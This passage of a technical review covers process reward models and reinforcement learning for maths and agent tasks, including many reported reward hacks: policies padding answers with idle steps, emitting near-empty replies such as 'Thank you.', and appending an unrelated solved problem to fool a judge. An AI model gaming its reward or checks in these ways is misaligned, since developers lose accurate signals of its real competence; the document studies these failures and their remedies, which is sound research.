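Even human labels push a PRM towards high scores, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, counted the labels in PRM800K. Only 14.2% of the solutions are correct throughout, but 73.1% of the steps are correct. PRMs are usually trained to classify each step separately as right or wrong. If a PRM can't tell which a step is, the guess that minimises its training loss is the overall share of correct steps, about 0.73, so every step it is unsure about passes a cut-off of 0.5.

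Agrawal and colleagues call the result "overcredit bias". They list several scorers' results on PRMBench. *GPRM* (2026) describes PRMBench as a benchmark in which a model has to find every wrong step in a solution, not only the first.

| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95% | 31% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 51% |
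| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% |

The PRM in the second row, the Qwen team's released model, accepts more than two-thirds of the wrong steps in PRMBench, even though it did so well on ProcessBench. But the bias isn't universal, despite the paper's claim that existing models consistently lean towards "correct". GenPRM-7B, which writes out an assessment before giving its verdict, rejects almost half of the correct steps.

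Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting wrong work does more damage than rejecting good work, and they prove a version of this for best-of-N selection. Suppose a reward model simply accepts or rejects whole solutions. A share p of the solutions is correct, and the model accepts all of those plus a share α of the incorrect ones. As the number of samples grows, the chance of selecting a correct solution approaches

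p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If a quarter of the solutions are correct and the model accepts half of the incorrect ones, the chance that an accepted solution is correct never exceeds 40%, however many solutions the policy writes. A model that rejects some correct solutions but accepts no incorrect ones will eventually accept a correct one if the policy keeps writing solutions.

Real models make both mistakes, which makes the contrast less sharp. If a model accepts 10% of the incorrect solutions and every correct one, the ceiling is 77%. If it also rejects half of the correct ones, the ceiling falls to 62.5%, so rejecting correct solutions reduces accuracy as well as wasting time.

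Their remedy, PRISM, trains the PRM on pairs of possible next steps that follow the same beginning, one right and one wrong. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the right and wrong step, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the gap between the scores matters, so the PRM gains nothing by rating everything highly. To get more pairs without new human labels, the researchers took steps from later in the same solution and treated them as wrong at the earlier point, where they come too soon.

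Applying this to the Qwen PRM cut the share of wrong PRMBench steps it accepted from 69% to 47%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4% to 13%. Ordinary training with the extra data had reduced acceptance of wrong steps only to 67%, so most of the improvement came from comparing steps. The detailed results don't support the abstract's claim of better F1 on ProcessBench. F1 rose from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K, hardly changed on MATH and fell from 66.7 to 64.8 on OlympiadBench. On ProcessBench, the retrained PRM found more of the errors but also raised more false alarms, so it became stricter without getting better overall at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

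### Repaired errors and favoured phrases

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* traces inflated Monte Carlo labels to self-correction. On part of PRM800K, hard labels agreed with human labels 61% to about 67% of the time across seven models used to continue the solutions. Larger models did not reliably produce better labels.

The paper's first remedy addresses cases like the sign error. A judge model reads each continuation that reaches the right answer and checks whether a later step explicitly retracts the step being scored. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. For one continuing model, this raised agreement with the human labels from 61% to 68%, or to 71% with a larger judge. A PRM trained on labels corrected this way scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, up from 30.4.

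The second remedy corrects labels that remain wrong, such as those on correct steps whose continuations all failed for other reasons. Wherever the PRM's own score differs strongly from a label, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. After several rounds the PRM reached 57.4, slightly above the 56.5 that the Qwen team got from human labels alone. It learned from only 128,000 solutions and needed no human step labels.

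Style is a less certain cause. Song and colleagues, who treat it as a confounder, looked for evidence inside two PRMs. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, and searched for features that were unusually active on wrong steps with high scores. Averaging out the influence of these features lowered the scores of such steps by about 0.04 and left the scores of other steps almost unchanged. Doing the same with randomly chosen features had hardly any effect.

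Song and colleagues then used the adjusted scores in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the highest scores. Average accuracy rose modestly, from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. After a typical reduction of 0.04, the step with the impossible condition 5 ≤ x ≤ −5 would still score about 0.93. Either style explains little of the overcrediting, or this method removes little of style's influence. The search also picks out whatever accompanies overrated steps, which may not be style.

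### Idle steps are a different problem

PRMBench tests whether a PRM overrates idle steps, because it also grades PRMs on simplicity, which includes spotting redundant steps. ProcessBench can't show this, because it counts a solution as sound if it has no mistakes, so a PRM is right to approve even a line like "Let us read the question again". In the PRMBench results that Agrawal and colleagues report, redundancy is the weakest of the Qwen PRM's nine categories, at 49.1. Its average for soundness, which is closer to what ProcessBench measures, is 71.0. PRISM raised the redundancy score only to 53.5.

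Under each of three labelling methods, a PRM that scores idle steps highly has learned its labels correctly. Idle steps pass under Lightman and colleagues' scoring rule, and Monte Carlo labelling gives them the same value as the steps before them. Zhang and colleagues told their judge model to check whether each paragraph is logically and mathematically valid, and a restatement of the question meets that standard.

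So the first premise is stronger for idle steps than for false ones. More accurate correctness labels can teach a PRM to reject more false steps, as the Qwen results show, but they won't lower the score of a correct step that is useless. That would take labels for something else, such as whether the step made progress.

### How newer scorers compare

In the Qwen team's comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini judged steps much better than any PRM. This model, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, almost ten points above the best PRM. GPT-4o, which answers without such reasoning, scored 61.9.

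*OPV* (2025) reports that most reasoning models now reach an F1 above 90% on ProcessBench when they only have to detect whether a solution contains an error, which is easier than identifying the wrong step. The paper also points out that the solutions in ProcessBench come from models that don't reason at length and tend to make elementary mistakes, and that all the problems have checkable answers. On the paper's own, harder benchmark, most open reasoning models still had trouble identifying where the error was.

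PRMs have made less progress. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still found a Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, then twenty months old, the strongest overall in its ProcessBench comparison, though the paper's new method beat it on the MATH portion. Gadetsky and colleagues have shown that a PRM can learn something without labels. They trained one to match another language model's estimates of where the first error lies, made over many solutions at once. The PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, while the same language model judging one solution at a time averaged about 37.

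Using a judge model instead of a PRM doesn't guarantee strictness. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) tested four judge models on whole solutions from the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. One passed 98% of the sound solutions but located only 46% of the errors, while another located 81% of the errors but passed only 79% of the sound solutions. Small judges remain weak on harder problems. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), two models with 7 and 24 billion parameters found about half of the first errors on GSM8K and a third on Omni-MATH.

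Agents' steps are harder to judge than steps in written maths. *AgentProcessBench* (March 2026) tested how well models judge the steps of agents that use tools such as web search. The best of three then-recent GPT-5.2 variants classified 75% of steps correctly and located the first error 61% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's accuracy on single steps was only 2.9 points lower on longer assistant tasks than on fairly simple look-up questions, but its accuracy at finding the first error was 16.8 points lower.

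The gap has therefore narrowed most for large judge models on maths problems with known answers. It remains wide for agents and for small PRMs, which are attractive because they can score every step in a single pass over the solution.

Zhang and colleagues' first PRMs gave disappointing results, but they did not propose abandoning step scores. They recommended testing PRMs on single steps as well as by best-of-N selection, and combining Monte Carlo labels with a judge model's. They also wanted to make fuller use of existing human labels, and wrote that the best way to use a PRM in reinforcement learning was still unexplored.

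## What happens when a model is trained to raise its step scores

Developers usually combine step scores in one way to select a solution and in another to train a policy. In best-of-N selection, the score of a whole solution is typically the product of its step scores or the lowest of them, so an extra step can never raise it. In reinforcement learning, the standard method adds the scores up. The credit for a step is its return, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the attempt:

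Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for step t, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. γ is at most 1, and developers often set it to 1 for language models.

Suppose a policy adds 100 idle steps to a solution and the PRM scores each one 0.2. With γ = 1, they add 100 × 0.2 = 20 to the return, while a right answer might add 1. The PRM may be judging these steps correctly, since 0.2 is a low score, but any score above zero makes a longer attempt's return higher. If the PRM were instead used to select among candidate solutions by multiplying their step scores, the same steps would multiply the solution's score by 0.2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, and almost any other candidate would be chosen over it.

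An untrained policy rarely writes 100 idle steps in a row, but some of its attempts contain a few more idle steps than others. If those attempts receive more reward, training reinforces the padding, which grows from batch to batch.

### Near-empty steps and a return of 146

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled experiment. Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate value. One run rewarded only right answers. Others added either an ORM's score or a PRM's step scores to that reward. The PRM had been trained on hard Monte Carlo labels with eight continuations per step. A right answer was worth 5 and each step was worth its score, so 25 steps that made no progress but scored 0.2 each would earn as much as solving the problem.

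With the step scores added, the model's answers became much longer and contained many more steps. One question asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model's first five steps were "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve", none of which gave an actual pattern, number or formula. The PRM scored them between 0.93 and 0.98. The answer ended in steps of a single word or an emoji, such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The return was 146.42. No step can score more than 1, so the answer must have had more than 140 steps.

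To confirm the cause, Gao and colleagues padded a correct solution by hand, either with nonsense such as "Step done" or with copies of a step from the middle. Both kinds of padding raised the summed step score above the original's. Some padded versions still scored higher than the original under two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the scores by the number of steps.

### Limiting what a step can earn

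Their own remedies change the step scores before training uses them. Clip subtracts a threshold η and removes anything above zero:

r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. In a solution with K steps,

r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, r′ₖ = rₖ for k = K − 1, and r′ₖ = 0 for k = K

The last step gets no reward from the PRM because the reward for a right answer already covers it. The example uses a solution with five step scores and η = 0.8. The last four columns show each step's return, excluding the reward for a right answer.

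| Step | PRM score | Summed | Clip | Delta | Clip, then Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.8 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.9 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Summing gives the weak third step more credit than the two better steps after it because it comes earlier. Clip penalises the weak step and the two before it. Under Delta, the later terms cancel, so each step except the last gets its own score as credit. Combining Clip and Delta penalises only the weak step.

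If the policy appends 100 idle steps scored 0.2, summing adds 20 to the return of every earlier step, Clip subtracts 60, and Delta leaves the returns of the first four steps unchanged. Delta still allows some spurious step credit. An idle step that the PRM scores 0.9 gets zero under Clip but 0.9 under Delta, which may be more than a useful but difficult step would get.

The table shows accuracy on the MATH test set, first when the model always writes its most likely next token and then when it samples.

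| Reward | Most likely token (%) | Sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Right answer only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Right answer + ORM | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Right answer + step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Right answer + normalised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Right answer + normalised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.4 | 12.8 |
| Right answer + Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
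| Right answer + Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Right answer + Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Training on unmodified step scores made the model less accurate than before training within one pass through the training questions, and its accuracy fell further later. Normalising the scores only delayed the decline. The outcome reward model (ORM), which predicts whether an answer is right, made no difference, probably because it adds nothing when a program can check the answer.

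Clip and Delta changed the effect of step scores from seriously harmful to slightly helpful. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the modified step scores to the reward for right answers raised accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points when answers were sampled. When the models always chose the most likely token, the change ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

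In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) changed how the scores are combined. Their PRM learned from the human labels in PRM800K and scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, slightly above the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels. Cheap labels therefore can't explain why training a 7-billion-parameter maths model with summed credit collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model's average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding verifiable rewards on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

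In one training attempt, the model had to rotate a complex number. It wrote three planning steps and six calculation steps, with mistakes in the calculation. The process reward model (PRM) could give wrong steps negative scores, and each step's credit was its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The first planning step got +2.54. The first calculation step was correct and scored 0.90, but its credit was −0.17 because of the errors after it. The update therefore made planning more likely and calculating less likely. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls this a structural bias, since a few high-scoring steps can make up for wrong ones.

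The alternative, which Cheng and colleagues call PURE, treats a solution as only as good as its worst step. Training maximises the expected value of min(r₁, …, rₙ). If step w has the lowest score, the return is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) for t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 for t > w

In the five-step example, the first three steps get 0.3 and the last two get nothing. Appending 100 idle steps scored 0.2 lowers the minimum to 0.2, so padding no longer pays. To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE keeps the sum but first reweights the scores:

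r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A small T puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. At T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the weak step in the example gets almost 99% of the weight. In the rotation problem, even a much softer version of the rule gives all nine steps negative credit, and the first wrong step gets the most.

Cheng and colleagues then trained three models with step rewards alone, with verifiable rewards alone, and with step rewards on every problem plus verifiable rewards on 10% of them. These are the average accuracies on five benchmarks.

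| Model | Untrained | Step rewards | Verifiable rewards | Step + 10% verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Step rewards alone did about as well as verifiable rewards, and combining the two did best on all three models. Runs with step rewards also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems.

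These results make step rewards look safer than they were, because each figure comes from the best checkpoint saved during training. In the step-reward run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reward hacking began at update 270, with the PRM's rewards rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing eventually happened in every run on step rewards alone, even at half the learning rate of the other runs. The mixture's five-point lead over verifiable rewards on the same model is also fragile, since 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems. The leads on the other two models depend much less on that set.

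### Hacks that involve writing less

Adding steps can't raise a policy's lowest step score, but leaving out steps that might score badly can. Two of the three hacks Cheng and colleagues describe reduce the number of steps.

The exception is planning without solving, which results from summed credit. One answer about a sum of three trigonometric terms has seven steps, each with a heading. The last is called "Combine Results to Compute the Final Value", but the answer never gives a value.

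Another hack is to put the whole solution into one step. The training code splits answers into steps at blank lines, and the model learned to stop writing them. In one single-step answer, it calculated the median of a triangle as √545 instead of 30. Training subtracts a baseline from each reward to judge whether it was better than usual. Here the baseline was subtracted once per step, so answers with more steps lost more. Spreading the baseline over tokens removed the incentive to write fewer steps.

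A policy can start writing fewer steps for reasons other than exploiting step rewards. *ExpRL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model almost stopped writing step markers during training with process rewards. The paper attributes this mainly to a limit on answer length, because a similar model trained without the limit kept writing them.

The last hack is a nearly empty response, such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." This hack eventually ended the runs on step rewards alone. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for a step does not depend on whether anything follows. "Thank you." contains no mathematical error, so a PRM that has learned to detect errors is unlikely to give it a low score. A verifiable reward does penalise it, because the answer is missing.

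Verifiable rewards did not prevent every collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step rewards in the mixture, training of Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at update 365. Four updates earlier, the model had begun to produce long, repetitive responses with correct final answers, which both the answer check and the PRM accepted. Giving zero reward to responses that a program flagged as repetitive hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words.

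### A repetition with other scorers

Gadetsky and colleagues reran PURE's code on the same three models with their own PRMs, three times for each combination, and their results contradicted the claim that 10% verifiable rewards are enough. When they used a PRM trained on human labels, hacking occurred on every model, with or without the verifiable rewards. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it began within 50 updates. In one comparison on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it began earlier with the verifiable rewards than without them. The policies ended up writing empty or very short answers.

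Their learning rate was twice what Cheng and colleagues used for step rewards alone, which may have made their step-only runs less stable. But the original mixed runs used the same rate, so it can't explain why the mixture failed. The different PRM is a more likely cause.

The PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained without any labels was harder to hack. Both maths models finished training on its scores alone with no sign of hacking, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one averaged about four points higher on three benchmarks than it did when trained with verifiable rewards. Qwen2.5-7B began hacking at around update 100, but in a milder form, writing one correct opening step and then stopping. For an equation in c, it wrote that it would eliminate the denominators by cross-multiplying, then only restated the equation, and the PRM gave it 0.98.

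To find out what made the difference, they trained another PRM with ordinary supervision on labels produced by the unsupervised one. The empty answers disappeared, and the policy instead wrote full solutions as one long step. This suggests the labels strongly influence which hack a policy finds. The unsupervised PRM still trails the best supervised PRMs on ProcessBench, so a PRM can be harder to exploit without being better at locating errors.

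### Judge models can be exploited too

Cheng and colleagues hoped a judge that writes out its reasoning would resist nearly empty answers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to explain its verdict on each step before deciding whether the whole solution was correct. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy and found three hacks, which depended on how they turned the judge's verdicts into a reward.

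A policy can raise its reward by adding steps even when the step verdicts are averaged rather than summed. When 40% of the reward came from the share of steps marked correct, the policy split easy arithmetic into ever smaller pieces. A problem that took 19 steps at training step 80 took 39 by training step 270. If two of 19 steps are wrong, 89% are correct, and adding 20 correct steps raises that to 95%. When a different formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its entire solution inside one pair of step tags.

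In the most damaging hack, the policy attempted the assigned problem, then appended a different problem with a correct solution. The judge approved the appended solution in its final verdict, so the reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one marked answer, with nothing after it, stopped this.

With that rule in place, rewarding only the final verdict gave 47.4% average accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for verifiable rewards. The judge's checking of each step seems to have contributed. On three of the benchmarks, the judge that explained each step led to 41.1% accuracy, compared with 33.5% for one trained to give only a final verdict.

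Rahman and colleagues got their best result on those three benchmarks, 44.0%, by using the step verdicts to withhold credit. They did not penalise tokens in a correct step of a rejected solution or reward tokens in a wrong step of an accepted one. Without a penalty on the number of steps, though, this rule also led to padding.

### Larger models and other tasks

A more recent test used a larger policy and a task outside maths. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to edit film trailers with software tools. A separate judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored every turn. The advantage for turn t of attempt i was

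Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ(outcome) + λAᵢ,ₜ(process)

The process term compares a turn's score with other attempts' scores at the same turn number, and λ sets the term's weight. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates, while in another it fell from 0.5 to zero between updates 20 and 30.

| Reward | Average task score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
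| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome + fixed turn scores | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome + fading turn scores | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

With fixed turn scores, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The policy kept inspecting footage and calling tools until it ran out of budget, often without delivering an edit. The fixed-score formula doesn't add up scores over later turns, so summing can't be the only cause of excessive length. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the policy overused habits the judge rewarded because they are useful at first, such as looking at the footage. Even the fixed scores beat outcome rewards on the longest of the four task types, by 0.239 to 0.201, and the fading scores reached 0.293. A judge model, rather than fixed checks, supplied all of the outcome reward on one task type and part of it on another.

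Similar failures appear with other scorers and tasks. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports that under two kinds of step-scoring model, rewards rose while outputs became long and repetitive and accuracy fell. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learning to write critiques repeated identical ones, which raised its process reward and lowered its outcome reward.

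There is therefore good evidence for the first half of the second premise, that training against step scores amplifies their errors, in policies of up to 9 billion parameters. Some of this should carry over to larger policies. If every extra step brings a positive score, summing the scores favours longer answers whatever the model's size, and a more capable policy may find subtler ways to raise its scores. The film-editing judge was probably much stronger than the policy it scored, and developers of the most capable models can't count on having such a judge.

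Larger policies might also be less prone to some of these hacks because they can earn the outcome reward more often. A small model that can't solve a problem can still write another idle step. We can't tell from these experiments how the two effects balance. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of PRMs much less than those of models that score whole answers.

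The main experiments also kept the scorer fixed while the policy changed, which gave the policy time to learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. Both Cheng and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues propose updating the scorer during training, but DeepSeek argued against learned rewards partly because of the resources such retraining requires.

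## Rewarding progress instead of correctness

Clip, Delta and PURE change only how a developer combines step scores. Another repair changes what the scores measure, by rewarding each step for the change it makes in the chance of success. A step that leaves that chance unchanged should then earn nothing, however sound it looks. The idea is older than language models, and so is a proof that such rewards, set up correctly, don't change which policy is best.

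### Step rewards that cancel out

Researchers often add small rewards along the way for agents that would otherwise rarely reach their goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can go badly wrong. One agent, rewarded for progress towards a goal while it learned to ride a bicycle, learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known failures of shaping to the form of the added reward. Their alternative is

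R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before step a, s′ is the situation after it, and R is the original reward. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each situation a number. With γ = 1, the added reward is the rise in potential, so a loop that ends where it began earns no added reward.

The same thing happens over a whole attempt. With γ = 1, the added rewards sum to

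[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(end) − Φ(sₙ)] = Φ(end) − Φ(s₁)

because the potentials in between cancel, as the values did in the algebra example. If Φ(end) is zero for every finished attempt, the total is −Φ(s₁), which depends only on the prompt. Every attempt at a problem then loses the same amount, and the policy that was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Apart from rescaling the original reward, any other change may make a worse policy come out on top, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

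For a reasoning problem, the natural potential is the value. Each step of the algebra example then earns its advantage, which is zero for the restatement and the empty "let me double-check". The five steps together earn 0.30, and writing the right answer earns another 0.10, which is the outcome reward of 1 minus the last potential of 0.90. The total of 0.40 is the outcome reward minus the starting value of 0.60. A hundred more empty remarks would add nothing to the total, and would reduce it a little if γ were slightly below 1.

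The guarantee holds even if the potential is a poor estimate of the value. Suppose a scorer raises its estimate by 0.15 whenever "let me double-check" appears. The phrase adds an undeserved 0.15 to the reward, but the attempt loses the same amount by the time it ends, when the potential drops to zero. This cancellation requires the potential at the end to be fixed rather than set to the scorer's estimate for the finished solution.

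*Linking Process to Outcome* shows what happens without that condition. Its scorer estimates h, the chance that a step is the first to make the reasoning unrecoverable, and the step's reward is log(1 − h). This is never above zero, so padding can't raise the total reward. But the rewards add up to the logarithm of the scorer's final estimate of the probability that the answer is right. A policy trained on them alone is therefore maximising a learned prediction of the outcome, and could still exploit errors in that prediction.

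Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on rewards from this rule, with no answer checks, averaged 48.5% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained on rewards from an ordinary PRM. The paper describes the result as on par with training on answer checks. Combining the rule's rewards with answer checks raised the average only to 49.7%.

### What shaping can and can't change

Potential-based rewards have little effect when training credits a step with its return. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, the return from situation s is R − Φ(s). Φ(s) is fixed before the policy chooses its next step, so subtracting it doesn't favour any choice over another. The average update is the same as with the outcome reward alone, although individual updates may be less noisy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves a related result for agents that learn a table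 of expected rewards. Shaping produces the same updates as starting the table from different initial guesses.

This also qualifies the claim that idle steps earn zero. The restatement's own reward is zero, but its return in the successful attempt is 1 − 0.60 = +0.40, because the later rewards include the success. In a failed attempt its return is −0.60. Since 60% of attempts succeed, its return averages zero. For the restatement to get zero every time, training has to credit each step only with its own progress and ignore later rewards. This is safe if progress is exactly the current policy's advantage, but it can change what the policy learns if progress is measured another way.

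### Why advantage works as a reward and value does not

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask which step scores can stand in for the original reward. They prove that the advantage function of any policy will do, even a bad one. Call that reference policy μ, and let Aᵘ(s, a) be the amount by which step a raises the expected reward if μ takes the remaining steps. The proof uses a known result called the performance difference lemma:

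J(π) − J(μ) = E[Aᵘ(s₁, a₁) + Aᵘ(s₂, a₂) + … + Aᵘ(s_H, a_H)]

J is a policy's expected total reward, H is the number of steps, and the average is over attempts by π, the policy in training. We can derive this by starting with an attempt made entirely by μ and letting π take over the first step, then the first two, and so on. Each handover changes the expected reward by the average advantage of the step π just took over, and these changes add up to the difference between the policies' expected rewards. Since J(μ) doesn't depend on π, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest expected reward.

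The expected reward after a step, known as the Q-function, has no such guarantee. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie give a counterexample with two moves. The first move goes left or right and gives no reward. After going left, a good second move gives a reward of 1 and a bad one gives 0. After going right, the rewards are 2/3 and 1/2. The reference policy goes left and always makes the bad second move.

| Path | Actual reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
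|---|---|---|---|
| Left, good move | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Left, bad move | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Right, good move | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Right, bad move | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A policy trained on the summed Q-values turns right and loses a third of the available reward. The sum counts the expected reward of the right-hand branch twice, once at the turn and again at the second move. The advantages subtract what was already expected, so they add up to the actual reward on every path. Soft Monte Carlo labels estimate Q-values, so summing them causes the same double counting as in the third column. Subtracting the previous label from each one corrects this.

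### Estimation error and coverage

A real scorer only estimates the advantage. For that case, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one:

max J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2H√C · ε + ε_alg

Here π̂ is the trained policy, ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on its data, and ε_alg is how far training falls short of the highest possible estimated reward. C measures coverage and is the largest ratio, across all steps and situations, of how often some policy could take that step in that situation to how often this occurs in the data.

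With five steps, an error of 0.01 and perfect optimisation, the loss is at most 2 × 5 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.2 if C is 4. If C is 10,000, the bound is 10, which is useless when the total reward lies between 0 and 1. Language models are much closer to the second case, because each situation includes everything written so far and new text keeps producing situations that are not in the data. The theorem also assumes that the effect of each step on the situation is known. That is true of a written solution, where a step just adds text, but not of an agent using a website.

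The factor H matters for idle steps because errors in separately estimated advantages add up, whereas differences in one potential cancel. If a scorer gives every idle step 0.02 instead of zero, a hundred of them earn 2, twice the reward for a right answer. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PURE avoids summing because errors accumulate in this way. A developer who wants the cancellation should train one value model and take differences between its values, with the potential fixed at the end.

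### Measuring progress with a second policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, built a scorer called a process advantage verifier. It predicts how much a step changes the chance of success when a separate "prover" policy finishes the solution. They needed a second policy because the trained policy's own advantages give the same average update as the outcome reward.

The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. A very weak prover almost always fails, whether the last step was good or bad, and a very strong one almost always succeeds. In both cases a step barely changes the prover's chance of success, so the advantages are close to zero and add almost nothing to the outcome reward.

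One family of provers samples K continuations from the policy and keeps a correct one if there is one. If a single continuation succeeds with probability q, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ. If a step raises q from 0.10 to 0.20, the policy's own chance of success rises by 0.10. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the step's progress is 0.25. With K = 32, the prover's chance rises only from 0.966 to 0.999, so the progress is 0.03. When Setlur and colleagues used the scores to guide a search over partial solutions, K = 4 worked better than K = 2 or K = 32.

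The paper also reports an experiment that used a strong prover's Q-values as rewards. The trained policies only rephrased the question. A strong prover can solve the problem after any number of restatements, so each restatement gets a high Q-value. If the developer instead subtracts the value before the step and rewards the difference, called the advantage, the same prover gives a restatement a reward of about zero.

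In the main experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on maths problems, starting from fine-tuned versions. Each step's credit was

Q(s, a) + αAᵘ(s, a)

The first term is the policy's own expected outcome, the second is the step's progress under the prover, and α weights the second. Accuracy rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger. Both models did more than 7% better than with training on outcomes alone (more than 6% according to the paper's abstract) and needed about a sixth as many training samples. The 2-billion-parameter model was the better prover for both policies, even though each policy soon surpassed it.

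Setlur and colleagues attribute the gain to exploration. An outcome reward penalises every step of a failed attempt, while progress rewards reinforce its useful steps. Given 16 or 32 tries, the trained policy with search solved hard problems that the fine-tuned model had not solved in 256.

The sixfold saving applies to the reinforcement learning. Before that starts, the developer has to train the scorer on sampled solutions, with extra continuations sampled from every step. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, estimate that step labels made this way need about ten times as many samples as outcome labels.

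The method also gives up the theoretical guarantee, because it credits each step with its own progress under the prover and leaves out later progress. In the two-move game, suppose the policy has learned to make good second moves, and α = 1. Going left gets 1 + 0 = 1 and going right gets 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6, so the policy learns to go right. It would learn to go left only if α were below 2/3. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on improvement that accounts for this. The bound rises when the prover distinguishes more sharply between the policy's possible steps, and falls when the prover's ranking of those steps conflicts with the policy's own. The reference policy in the game distinguishes clearly between the two branches but ranks them in the wrong order.

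### Updating the scorer as the policy learns

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, retrains its scorer on every batch instead of keeping it fixed, and needs no step labels. It relies on a construction from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The scorer is a language model πᵩ, and its reward for a token is

r(yₜ) = β log [πᵩ(yₜ | earlier text) / π_ref(yₜ | earlier text)]

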